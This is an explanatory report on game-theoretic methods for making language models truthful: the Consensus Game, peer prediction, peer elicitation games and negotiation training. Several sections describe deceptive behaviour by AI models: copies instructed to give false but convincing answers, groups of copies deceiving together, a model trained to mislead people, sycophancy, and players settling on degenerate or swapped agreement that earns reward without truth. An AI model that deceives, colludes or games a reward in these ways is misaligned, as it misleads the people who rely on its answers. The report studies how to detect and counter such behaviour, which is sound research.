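Games of this kind are called signalling games. In most of them, the signals start out meaningless, and the players learn from their rewards what each one stands for. Here the signals are English answers, which already have meanings, but the payoff does not depend on those meanings.

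### Equilibria that ignore the truth

Suppose Honolulu and Nairobi are the only candidates. Three of the possible pairs of strategies are:

| | Generator's answer for "correct" | Generator's answer for "incorrect" | Discriminator's guess for Honolulu | Discriminator's guess for Nairobi | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Honolulu | Nairobi | correct | incorrect | 1 |
| Swapped | Nairobi | Honolulu | incorrect | correct | 1 |
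| Label ignored | Honolulu | Honolulu | correct | correct | ½ |

All three are Nash equilibria. In the swapped pair, both players treat Nairobi as Obama's birthplace and earn the maximum payoff. If only one of them switched to the truth, its payoff would fall to 0. Jacob and colleagues use this example to show that the plain game doesn't favour true answers. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the same pair of mirror-image solutions in the simplest signalling game, with two states and two messages.

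When the generator ignores the label, the discriminator can't infer the label from its answer, so any guess is right half the time. If the discriminator always guesses "correct", the generator earns ½ on average whatever it picks. Neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, so the players can get stuck in this equilibrium even though both would earn more in either of the other two.

The problem gets worse with longer lists of candidates. With four, there are 14 ways to call some correct and the rest incorrect, and each can earn the full payoff, but only one picks out the true answer alone. In *Truth or Deceit?*, Zhang, Zang and Kainz (2024) study a variant in which both players rank the candidates and earn reward if their rankings match. Any ranking can then be an equilibrium, so four candidates give 24 possible equilibria. They call an equilibrium collusion when it has nothing to do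 with the generator's label. This report calls it degenerate agreement, since the players need not be evading any rule.

### The starting policy as an anchor

Jacob and colleagues' remedy is to make each player pay for moving away from its starting policy, which comes from the language model's own probabilities. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a policy P and a starting policy S, it is

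KL(P, S) = Σ_y P(y) × log(P(y) / S(y))

The divergence is zero when P and S are identical, and it grows fastest when P puts a lot of probability on something that had low probability under S. If a player starts with 80% on Honolulu and 20% on Nairobi, moving to 90% and 10% gives a divergence of 0.04, while reversing to 20% and 80% gives 0.83. The penalty on drift in GRPO is usually of this kind too.

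The generator's payoff becomes

½ Σ_v Σ_y π_G(y | v) × π_D(v | y) − λ_G × KL(π_G, starting π_G)

and the discriminator's has the same form, with its own weight λ_D and its own starting policy. The penalty applies separately for each label the generator may see and each answer the discriminator may see.

Jacob and colleagues adjust the model's probabilities to get the starting policies. For each answer, they take the probability that the model gives it when asked for a correct answer and divide it by the sum of its probabilities when asked for a correct answer and when asked for an incorrect one. They then rescale the results to add up to one. Suppose the model gives Chicago a probability of 0.5 in both cases, and gives Honolulu 0.4 when asked for a correct answer and 0.1 when asked for an incorrect one. Before rescaling, Chicago scores 0.5 and Honolulu 0.8, so Honolulu moves ahead. The adjustment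 removes the advantage of answers that the model gives often whether it is asked for a correct answer or an incorrect one.

The players then adjust their policies over many rounds. After round t, the generator's new policy is

π_G(y | v) ∝ exp{ [Q(y | v) + λ_G × log(starting π_G(y | v))] / [1/(η_G × t) + λ_G] }

where ∝ means "proportional to", Q(y | v) is half the average probability with which the discriminator has so far guessed v for answer y, and η_G is a learning rate. The discriminator's rule mirrors this. Answers gain probability if the partner reads them as intended or if they were likely at the start. As t grows, the term with the learning rate fades, and a settled policy satisfies

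π_G(y | v) ∝ starting π_G(y | v) × exp(π_D(v | y) / (2λ_G))

Jacob and colleagues set all the penalty weights and learning rates to 0.1. At that weight, the partner can multiply the odds of one answer over another by at most e⁵, or about 148.

The method runs when the model answers a question. It adjusts a small table of probabilities for that question, over 5,000 rounds of about 40 microseconds each, and starts afresh on the next question. The model's weights never change, so the players' "learning" is a search for an equilibrium rather than training in the sense used so far.

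### Two answers, worked through

With two candidate answers, the whole game reduces to one equation. Let s be the probability with which each player starts on the truthful strategy, and p the probability at which it settles. For the generator, this means matching Honolulu with "correct" and Nairobi with "incorrect". For the discriminator, it means reading them that way. With a penalty weight of 0.1, an equilibrium satisfies

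log(p / (1 − p)) = log(s / (1 − s)) + 5(2p − 1)

The left side is the log-odds of the truthful strategy. On the right, the first term is the pull of the starting policy and the second is the pull of the partner. Solving the equation gives:

| Start on the truth | Truthful equilibrium | Swapped equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99.5% on the truth | 98.9% on the wrong answer |
| 80% | 99.8% on the truth | 96.2% on the wrong answer |
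| 85% | 99.9% on the truth | 92.6% on the wrong answer |
| 90% | 99.9% on the truth | None |

In the second row, s = 0.8 and p = 0.038, so the left side is −3.23 and the right side is 1.39 − 4.62, which is also −3.23. The swapped equilibrium disappears once both players start with more than about 86% probability on the truth.

At 90%, a pair that has reached the swapped strategy won't stay there. If one player is 96% committed to the wrong answer, the other's best reply is to be 92% committed, because its starting policy pulls it back. The first player's best reply to that is 88%, and the sequence continues with 83%, 75%, 57%, 19% and 0.5%. At 80%, the pull is weaker and the best reply to 96% is 96%, so neither player has a reason to change.

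The penalty alone therefore doesn't rule out the wrong answer for players that start at 80%. They avoid it because of where the search begins. In the first update, the term 1/(η × t) is 10, which outweighs everything else and puts both players at about 51% on the truth. The starting policy and the partner's record both still favour the truth slightly, so the players stay above 50% and climb to 99.8%.

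A heavier penalty, with a weight of 0.25 or more, would remove the swapped equilibrium and leave this two-answer game with only one, however weak the starting beliefs. But it would also keep the players closer to where they began. With a weight of 0.5, players that start at 80% stop at about 90%.

Jacob and colleagues have a general guarantee that a player's average policy stays near its starting policy, with a KL divergence of at most about 1/λ. When the weight λ is 0.1, the limit is about 10. If a player started at 80% and reversed completely, the divergence would be only 1.6, so the guarantee would allow it.

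### What the game added in 2023

Jacob and colleagues tested the method on two small models from Meta's first LLaMA family, and the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions that the 13-billion-parameter model answered correctly. MMLU covers many academic subjects, ARC covers school science, RACE tests reading comprehension, and HHH tests for helpful, honest and harmless answers.

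| Benchmark | Model's most probable answer | Starting generator | Starting discriminator | Discriminator after the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 45.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.2 | 73.0 | 65.0 | 76.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.9 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 61.4 |
| RACE-Middle | 60.1 | 64.8 | 58.3 | 68.6 |
| RACE-High | 47.9 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 62.8 |
| HHH | 60.2 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

Much of the gain over the usual method (the first column of scores) came from the adjusted starting policies. On ARC-Challenge, the 13B model gained 7.4 points from the starting generator and 2.1 more from the game. Jacob and colleagues note that the 7B model with the game scored 58.3 on the same benchmark, ahead of the 56.0 reported for a LLaMA model nine times its size. But the 7B model's starting generator alone had already scored 56.5.

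In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the game still beat the better of the two starting players, by 1.4 to 3.9 points. On the maths problems of GSM8K, where the model wrote 20 solutions to each, the game did little better than a majority vote (for the 13B model, 23.0% against 22.5%).

Later results were weaker. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, ran the method on three newer 7B models and took a majority vote of their answers. It scored 77.5% on ARC-Challenge and 59.7% on MMLU, while the models' most probable answers scored 77.0% and 60.0%. Chen and colleagues were proposing a rival method and may not have tuned this one, but the comparison suggests that the earlier gains depended on weaknesses of the early models.

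### When the starting beliefs are wrong

The anchor pulls both players toward whatever the model believed at the start. If both begin with 60% on Nairobi, the first row of the two-answer table applies with the cities exchanged, and they end with 99.5% on Nairobi. The final probability is therefore a poor guide to whether an answer is correct, because the game turns weak shared beliefs into near-certainty whether they are right or wrong.

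Having two players helps when they make different mistakes. Suppose the generator initially gives a 60% probability to the wrong answer, while the discriminator gives 80% to the right one. Under the update rule, both end at about 99% or more on the right answer because the discriminator's belief is stronger. If the mistaken player is more confident, the same rule moves both toward the wrong answer. One view wins almost completely, so the result is not a compromise.

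The HHH result for the 13B model may be an example. The starting discriminator scored 69.2% alone but only 61.1% after the game, close to the weaker generator. Jacob and colleagues raised the score to 70.6% by setting the generator's penalty weight to 0.01 and the discriminator's to 1, so that the generator changed more than the discriminator. To choose those weights in advance, a developer would need some questions with known answers to find out which player to trust.

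Chen and colleagues object more broadly that a discriminator can get a higher reward for approving a wrong answer than for rejecting it, if the generator presents that answer as correct. This is true of the plain game, and the anchor makes it less likely but doesn't rule it out. Their alternative uses several discriminators and a reward rule that gives nothing for uninformative agreement.

### Training a model to agree with itself

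No group discussed here has trained a model's weights on the full game, with both the reward for agreement and the penalty for drift, but several have used parts of it.

Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, had a model answer questions and then judge its own answers, and fine-tuned it on the cases where the two agreed. A model could score perfectly on consistency by approving everything, so they randomly asked for correct or incorrect answers, as in the Consensus Game, or shuffled the order of the options. Consistency in Alpaca-30B, a model from before this kind of training became common, rose from 60% to 93%, and its answers and judgements both improved. The random requests make approving everything useless, but they would not penalise a model that consistently swapped true and false, so only the model's existing knowledge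 guards against that.

Stronger pressure to agree can make a model less accurate. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, trained models so that their judgements ranked answers in the same order as their probabilities of producing them. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, this raised the correlation between the two for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, from 19.4 to 56.8, where 100 is perfect. But the model got worse at both producing and judging answers. A score for how highly it ranked the right answer when producing one fell from 52.8 to 9.6, and the share of right answers that it approved fell from 63.7% to 39.8%. The main version of RankAlign has no penalty for drifting from the original model, which may have contributed. Llama models lost little accuracy on the same task, though, so the missing penalty can't be the whole explanation.

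Agreement can also be the wrong target. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, so a good judge approves both, but a model asked for an example should rarely say oganesson. If training forces the two scores to match, it can push down right answers that are merely uncommon. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, correct for this with the score

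log P(answer | asked for a correct one) − log P(answer | asked for an incorrect one)

which serves the same purpose as Jacob and colleagues' adjustment to the starting generator. Their training method, FLORA, also uses some labelled answers, and it drops any pair in which the model's own judgement would push a labelled right answer down or a labelled wrong answer up.

The researchers measured how often the corrected score ranked a right answer above a wrong one. For Gemma-4-31b on programming problems, this rose from 72.9% to 94.2%, compared with 84.5% for fine-tuning on the labels alone. But with a smaller Qwen model, fine-tuning on the labels alone did better (94.1% against 88.9%). The model's judgements didn't get worse in any of the five settings tested. The tests used fixed sets of answers, so they don't show whether the model's own first choice improved.

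*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) comes closest to using an equilibrium as a training reward, though it uses many attempts by a single model. It modifies test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model answers each test question repeatedly and every attempt that matches the majority answer earns a reward. *CoRE* replaces the vote with a contest among the attempts. Attempts support each other only if they reach the same answer, and the support is stronger if their reasoning is similar and the model produced them with confidence. Each attempt starts with an equal share of weight, and its share grows when it has more support than average. When the shares settle, the answer with the most weight becomes the target for GRPO training.

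Because the shares start equal, a larger group has a head start, much as a likely answer does in the Consensus Game. A group of n attempts overtakes a larger group of m only if

support within the smaller group > (m − 1)/(n − 1) × support within the larger group

If 8 attempts are right and 24 share the same wrong answer, the right ones need to support one another 3.3 times as strongly as the wrong ones do. This requirement falls with greater confidence in the right attempts and rises with greater confidence in the wrong ones.

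Over 42 combinations of model and benchmark, CoRE raised accuracy by an average of 21.7 points, and majority voting raised it by 20.4. Large gains are possible without true answers because wrong answers usually differ from one another, while right ones match. When many attempts make the same mistake, training reinforces it. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, majority voting lowered one Qwen maths model's accuracy from 23.5% to 21.2%. CoRE reached 28.7% there, but Mehrish and Vascon acknowledge that their method can also fail when the model is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

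*Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation* (Yu, Imani and colleagues, 2026) keeps the anchor but drops the reward for agreement. A generator fills in lines of a tax form, and a verifier either stays silent or challenges an entry with a claim, an argument and evidence. The generator then keeps or revises the entry. Training updates the weights of both models, with a KL penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of each. The verifier gets 1 for challenging a wrong entry or staying silent on a right one, and 0 otherwise, whether or not the generator agrees. Because the reward depends on the true answer, the verifier has exactly one best choice for each entry, and the swapped strategy that got full marks in the Consensus Game would get nothing. The trained pair filled in forms more accurately than the untrained models or a generator trained alone, but the method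 needs a known answer for every line.

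## Rewarding answers that help predict other models' answers

The Consensus Game rewards both players for matching, so a false answer can get as much reward as a true one. Peer prediction instead rewards an answer for how much it helps someone guess another agent's answer. If every agent always gives the same answer, the guesser learns nothing new from seeing one, and the answer gets no reward. Economists devised the idea for surveys and reviews, where nobody can check people's opinions against the truth. Researchers have since used it to score and train language models.

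### Why paying for agreement suppresses minority reports

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) begins with ratings on sites such as eBay. If a seller has an excellent record, a buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to have a good one. So if the site rewards buyers for agreeing with one another, she will hide her bad experience.

In their numerical example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time if the quality is high and 45% of the time if it is low. A buyer who has a bad experience should still put a 54% probability on the next buyer having a good one. If she is rewarded for matching the next buyer's report, her best report is therefore "good".

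To fix this, Miller and colleagues score her on a prediction derived from her report. The organiser puts the probability that the next buyer reports a good experience at 54% if she reports a bad one, and at 71% if she reports a good one. Her score is the logarithm of the probability that the organiser gave to the next buyer's actual report. She believes 54% is correct, so she expects a score of −0.69 from an honest report and −0.75 from a false one.

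The organiser has to know the probabilities in advance, and buyers can get a higher reward from an equilibrium in which they aren't honest. If all buyers always report good experiences, each scores log 0.71, or −0.34, while honest buyers average −0.63. *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023) cites an online experiment in which people coordinated on the reports that paid most.

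*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) removed the need for prior knowledge by asking respondents for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Answers that are more common than respondents collectively predicted score highly, so people who believe they hold a minority view still do best by stating it. This is guaranteed only with a very large number of respondents.

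### Source, target and expert

Schoenebeck and Yu's version needs only three people. In their example, three friends watch a political debate. Alice predicts whom Bob will name as the winner, hears Chloe's opinion, and predicts again. Chloe earns a reward if her opinion improves Alice's prediction. Alice is the expert, Bob is the target and Chloe is the source.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied this to language models. For each question:

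1. Several participant models write answers.
2. An expert model estimates the probability of one participant's answer, the target, without seeing any other answer to the question.
3. The expert reads another participant's answer, the source, and estimates the probability again.
4. The source earns the difference between the two estimates, measured in logarithms.
5. The process repeats for the other pairs of participants and for any other experts, and each participant's score combines what it earned as a source.

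The score for one round is

score = log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

The target earns nothing in that round, but each participant writes only one answer, which serves in both roles. The expert is a language model, which can assign a probability to any text, so Qiu and colleagues read off the probability it gave to the target's exact words. It never judges whether an answer is right. The researchers first showed the expert three earlier questions with the same two participants' answers, so that it could learn how each tended to respond. Answers were typically 300–1,000 words long, and most of the score came from the reasoning rather than the final answer.

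### A yes/no question, worked through

Suppose two models answer yes/no questions. Each says yes half the time, and their honest answers match 80% of the time. Without seeing the source's answer, a well-informed expert gives the target's answer a probability of 0.5. After seeing it, the expert gives 0.8 to a matching answer and 0.2 to the opposite one. The source earns log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 if the answers match and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 if they differ. On average, honesty earns

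0.8 × 0.47 + 0.2 × (−0.92) ≈ 0.19

If both models always say yes, the expert soon learns to give yes a probability of 1 both before and after seeing the source's answer, so the score is log(1/1) = 0.

| Strategy | Average pay for agreement | Average peer prediction score |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 0.8 | 0.19 |
| Both always say yes | 1 | 0 |
| One always says yes while its partner is honest | 0.5 | −0.22 |
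| One reverses its honest answers while its partner is honest | 0.2 | −0.64 |
| Both reverse their honest answers | 0.8 | 0.19 |

In the third and fourth rows, the score is the dishonest model's, and the expert still expects honest answers. Both reward schemes penalize a model that is dishonest on its own, but only rewarding agreement also rewards two models for answering yes to everything.

Empty agreement gets zero reward only if the expert's predictions adjust to it. If the models start answering yes to everything while the expert still predicts their answers as if they were honest, every round gives a reward of 0.47, more than twice the reward for honesty. With a frozen expert, this could continue indefinitely. The three earlier questions in Qiu and colleagues' prompt give the expert a chance to adjust without changing its weights, but their training experiment does not test whether it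 would do so while the participants are learning.

### What the theorems guarantee

Qiu and colleagues' first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same prior, meaning that before anyone answers, they hold the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Under this assumption, it is an equilibrium for every participant to answer honestly and every expert to report its true probabilities. No other equilibrium gives a participant a higher expected score.

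The proof relies on the fact that the average score for honest answers equals the mutual information between two answers, which measures how much one reveals about the other. A model that changes its answers by a fixed rule can't increase this information. An expert scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual answer also does best by reporting its true beliefs.

The second theorem drops the shared prior. Participants and experts may hold different beliefs, provided that the beliefs come independently from the same distribution and don't differ without limit. With enough participants and experts, honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can expect to gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. The theorem holds with probability 1 − δ if the numbers of participants and of experts are both at least

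(16(I₀ + L₀) / ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

where I₀ limits how strongly one answer can bear on another, L₀ limits how far agents' beliefs can differ, and |A| is the number of possible answers. Suppose a question has four options and nobody ever gives any of them a probability below 1%. Then I₀ and L₀ are each at most about 4.6. With ε at 0.1, roughly half the honest score in the yes/no example, and δ at 0.05, the formula requires about 7,500 participants and as many experts. The proof mentions a term that grows with 1/ε², which would make the requirement larger still. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but Qiu and colleagues' training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the theorem does little to explain its results.

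The proof that honesty earns the highest reward covers the participants but not the experts. Qiu and colleagues propose rewarding an expert with the sum of its two log-probabilities, which is highest when answers are easy to predict. In the yes/no example, an expert earns −1.19 per round if the participants are honest and 0 if they always say yes. This wouldn't matter if the expert had no influence over the answers. But a model that played both expert and source and earned both rewards would get −1.00 for honesty and 0 for always saying yes. Schoenebeck and Yu avoid this by subtracting the first log-probability three times from the source's reward instead of once, which raises the total for honesty to 0.39 and leaves the total for always saying yes at 0. Qiu and colleagues dropped the factor of three to make the scores more stable for evaluation. They didn't train the expert, so the issue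 didn't arise in their experiments.

### What the highest-paying equilibrium leaves open

Honesty can get the same score as other equilibria. If both models reverse all their answers, each answer reveals as much about the other as before, and the score is still 0.19. Schoenebeck and Yu call this a permutation equilibrium and cite a proof that no mechanism without prior knowledge of the agents can reward honesty strictly more.

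Models that start out mostly honest are unlikely to drift into full reversal, because partial reversal scores lower. If both models reverse 10% of their answers at random, the average score falls from 0.19 to 0.08. It falls to 0.01 at 25% and 0 at 50%, then rises back to 0.19 at full reversal. Training therefore tends to stay near the starting policy, as it does in the Consensus Game. Long written answers may also be harder to reverse consistently than yes-or-no answers.

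A more practical problem is that an honest answer only reflects what the model believes. Two models that learned the same misconception will make the same mistake, and each one's mistake helps the expert predict the other's. The 80% match in the yes/no example earns 0.19 whether the models agree because they know the answers or because they read the same unreliable website. Training on grades has a similar problem when graders share errors.

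Qiu and colleagues compared average scores with average accuracy across many domains, and their results fit this concern. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method seems to work best where correct reasoning makes answers predictable.

The theorems also cover only one agent deviating at a time, so they don't rule out a group lying together. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, with one, two or three copies instructed to deceive. With a 7B expert, the honest copies scored higher when there was one deceiver, and the deceivers scored higher when there were two or three. With a 0.36B expert, the honest copies still scored higher when there were two deceivers, and results were mixed with three. Even then, a single deceptive copy would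 generally have scored higher by switching to honesty.

### A small expert against a larger judge

Peer prediction aims to help a weak model assess a strong one. Qiu and colleagues compared it with the usual alternative, in which a model reads an answer and scores it from 1 to 10. They ran honest and deceptive copies of the same participant model, telling the deceptive ones to give false but convincing answers, and measured how well each method's scores separated the two.

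The judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive participants were 5 to 20 times its size, because their answers convinced it. Peer prediction detected deception better as the size gap between the expert and the participants widened, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. With a 0.135B-parameter expert, it beat a 7B-parameter judge.

Qiu and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can work out the case alone barely needs the informant's testimony, but one who can't has to rely on it. An honest informant then helps a lot and a deceptive one does a lot of harm, so the gap between their scores grows.

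The trend is not smooth. When Qwen2.5-7B was the participant, its honest version outscored its deceptive version on 74% of questions with a 7B expert from the same family, 44% with a 3B expert, 77% with a 1.5B expert and 80% with a 0.5B expert. Chance would give 50%, so deception had a slight advantage with the 3B expert.

A separate test measured how well the scores predicted whether answers were correct, using participants with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives correlations, where 0 means no relationship:

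| Size of expert or judge | 0.135B | 0.36B | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

The correlations are low partly because they compare a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome, but that doesn't explain the negative correlation for the 7B expert, whose scores tended to be higher for wrong answers. A developer with a capable and trustworthy judge would have done better using it directly. Peer prediction was the better choice only when the available judge was much weaker than the models under test, and the developer would need some questions with known answers to choose the expert well.

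The deceptive participants in these tests had been told to deceive. Qiu and colleagues also tested a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people, and found the same overall trend.

### Training on the scores

For the training experiment, four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of 37,079 covering 85 domains. SmolLM-135M served as the expert. Qiu and colleagues paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones to make 120,000 pairs, without using the true answers. They then fine-tuned a Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They tried to repair the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

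The training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on pairs chosen by a judge, whether the judge was the same 0.135B model or a 7B one. The same training made little difference to the ordinary Llama model, which hadn't learned to deceive. The method therefore restored honesty more than it taught the model anything new.

The setup favoured honesty because three of the four copies were trying to answer correctly. A score that measured similarity to the majority might have picked many of the same answers. To address this in their detection tests, Qiu and colleagues used equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from different families, and found the same trend. They didn't repeat the training experiment with a deceptive majority.

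They also computed all the scores before training began, so the trained model couldn't change which answers earned high scores and had no live partners to adapt to or collude with. The experiment shows that the scores contain a useful signal about honesty, but it doesn't test whether the equilibrium in the theorems would hold if models kept writing new answers to raise their scores.

### Rewarding surprise while the model trains

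In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) trained a model on a related score to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to adjust answers to what a user seems to believe. They gave the model, the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3-3B, true/false questions together with a user's opinion. For each question, it wrote 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". Each response was scored with the others as its peers, and the scores were the reward for GRPO.

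Following Prelec, a response earned the logarithm of

share of the group giving this answer / share predicted for this answer

minus a penalty for an inaccurate prediction. Suppose 60% of the group answer "true" but every response predicts 50%. "True" earns log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 and "false" earns log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22. The penalty takes 0.02 from each, leaving 0.16 and −0.24. These always balance out across the group, so the responses can't all gain at once.

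Training cut the share of answers that changed under the user's influence from 23% to 4%, and raised accuracy under that influence from 80% to 93%. Training on the true answers instead cut the share to 5% and raised accuracy to 97%. The wider study covered five models, but on these questions sycophancy fell significantly only in SmolLM3 and Phi-3. Mytsyk and colleagues trained each configuration once and tested it on 100 questions.

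In two of the runs, the model came to give the same answer to everything. SmolLM3 did so when Mytsyk and colleagues removed the penalty for inaccurate predictions, and its accuracy under the user's influence fell by 29 points. Phi-3 did so even with the penalty, and the researchers had to use true answers to choose an earlier version of it. As the theory implies, a group that agrees unanimously and predicts that it will do so earns zero. But every response then earns the same reward, so GRPO has no signal to learn from and the model stays stuck.

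Models can also earn rewards while moving toward empty agreement. If their answers become uniform before the predictions adjust, the popular answer is more common than predicted and earns a positive reward. An out-of-date expert would cause the same problem in Qiu and colleagues' method. A zero reward for empty agreement therefore gives less protection during training than an equilibrium table suggests.

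Rewarding accurate predictions alone reduced sycophancy almost as much as the full score did. The theory didn't predict this either, because the accuracy of a response's prediction doesn't depend on which answer the response gives. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the wording of the prompt alone may have discouraged agreement, or that responses that gave the majority answer also tended to make better predictions. They tested neither explanation.

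In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) updated three different models together. The models answered each maths question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer served as the reference. Each earlier answer was scored by how much it raised the probability that the model that wrote it would produce the reference. The score set the size of each update, with larger updates for answers that scored worse.

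Over five passes through the data, accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 points on three sets of maths problems and then levelled off. The training used the test questions, though without their answers. Why the method works is also unclear, because each model trained on its own answer. According to the formula, a larger update makes a poorly scoring answer more likely, not less. The gains may come more from the models reading one another's work than from the score.

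### Peer Elicitation Games

Chen and colleagues use peer prediction to fix the Consensus Game. The generator still writes answers to fit a "correct" or "incorrect" label, but several discriminators judge each answer separately. Each discriminator's reward depends on how its verdicts compare with the others', and the generator earns a reward of 1 when its label matches the majority verdict.

The discriminators' pay doesn't need an expert. Chen and colleagues split a batch of questions into two halves and count how the verdicts of each pair of discriminators line up. For each half they compute

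(both approve × both reject) − (only the first approves × only the second approves)

and multiply the two results. Suppose each half has four answers, of which two are right and two are wrong. If both discriminators judge correctly, each half gives 2 × 2 − 0 = 4, and the pay is 16. If both approve everything, each half gives 4 × 0 − 0 = 0, so empty agreement again earns nothing. If only one discriminator reverses all its verdicts, each half gives 0 − 2 × 2 = −4, and the pay is still 16. In Qiu and colleagues' method, a lone model that reverses its answers loses reward as long as the expert expects honesty. Here it loses nothing, so the pay alone doesn't keep a discriminator from settling on reversed verdicts.

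Chen and colleagues prove that a discriminator maximises its expected reward by giving honest verdicts, whatever the others do. They assume that the discriminators' errors are independent given the true answer, because the models run separately. But models can make the same mistakes without communicating. The generator and two of the three discriminators came from the Qwen family. If most of the discriminators make the same mistake, the generator earns reward for matching it.

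Like the Consensus Game, the method adjusts probabilities for a set of answers and leaves the models' weights unchanged. The analysis of how the policies settle also assumes that they stay close to a truthful starting policy, which acts as another anchor. After 10 rounds, the discriminators' majority vote scored 87.0% on ARC-Challenge and 70.7% on MMLU, about 9 and 11 points above the best alternative. The two weaker discriminators improved most. On MMLU they rose from 42% and 46% to about 69%, while the strongest rose from 63% to 68%. On the much harder GPQA questions, the majority vote scored 22.5%, above the best alternative's 18.1% but below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

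## Two models with opposed values trained to negotiate an answer

The Consensus Game and the peer prediction experiments mostly used questions with one right answer. When two agents want different things, a good answer may be one that both can accept. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, trained a language model for this situation by having it argue both sides of a dilemma and rewarding it only if the two sides agreed. This comes closer to training for compromise than gifts, grades or rewards for matching answers do.

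### One episode

In one of the dilemmas, a therapist's client confesses to a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. Reporting the client would break confidentiality and end the therapist's career, but staying silent would leave an innocent person in jail. An episode goes as follows:

1. Two agents receive the dilemma and opposed personas. Here Agent A must honour patient confidentiality and Agent B must pursue justice for the innocent. Agent A is the model in training, and Agent B is a frozen copy of its current version.
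2. The agents talk for up to seven rounds, with one message each per round. Their prompt asks for solutions that fit their own persona, take account of the other's aims and advance a value called Collective Agency. To save memory, each agent sees only the last two rounds.
3. After each round, an OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, decides whether they have agreed on a concrete plan.
4. Once they agree, Agent A writes a final answer that summarises and justifies the plan.
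5. GPT-4o-mini scores the final answer from 0 to 5. If the agents never agree, the reward is 0.

In a sample dialogue from the trained model, Agent A first suggests reporting the crime anonymously. Agent B proposes guiding the client to confess voluntarily, as an act of restitution, and Agent A accepts. The model's final answer also recommends guiding the client towards confessing, but it does not cover what the therapist should do if the client refuses, which is the hardest part of the dilemma.

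### The score and the veto

The same group introduced Collective Agency in *Dynamic Alignment for Collective Agency* (2025). It means expanding everyone's capacity to act, and has four linked aspects: knowledge, benevolence, power (the ability to carry out intentions) and vitality (the ability to renew and endure). An answer scores 5 if it clearly advances all four, and 1 if it reduces people's agency, for example through coercion.

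GPT-4o-mini is an external judge. The partner gives no score, but neither agent can earn anything unless the other agrees.

The veto gives the agents less leverage than a buyer or seller has in a house sale. A seller can refuse a low offer because they benefit from a higher price. Here, one score covers the whole dialogue and doesn't depend on how well the plan serves either persona. An agent that blocks a plan because it conflicts with its persona can only lose reward, unless the next plan scores higher. Agent B, which holds the veto, is also always a copy of the latest model, so if the model learns to agree more readily, its partner does too.

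### A group of eight dialogues

For each dilemma and persona pair, the model produces eight dialogues, and GRPO compares their rewards as usual. Suppose seven of the dialogues score 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 and 4. The table shows how the advantages depend on what happens in the eighth:

| Eighth dialogue | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a 5 | Advantage of a 4 | Advantage of the eighth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
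| No agreement, reward 0 | 4 | 1.58 | +0.63 | 0 | −2.53 |
| Poor agreement, reward 2 | 4.25 | 0.97 | +0.77 | −0.26 | −2.32 |
| Good agreement, reward 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The failed dialogue gets a large negative advantage, so training makes its messages less likely. The failure also raises the standard deviation, which shrinks the difference in advantage between a 5 and a 4 from 2 to 0.63. In a group with a failure, training therefore pushes the models mostly toward reaching agreement and much less toward improving the answer.

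A poor agreement earns only slightly more than a failure, so the reward pushes the models to accept plans that the judge is likely to score at 4 or 5. Such plans were easy to find. The training dialogues already averaged about 4.1 early on.

Anantaprayoon and colleagues applied these advantages to the dialogue messages rather than the final answer, because they wanted to train negotiation, not summary writing. They also dropped the penalty for drifting from a reference policy, which leaves little besides the cap on each update to keep the model close to its starting behaviour.

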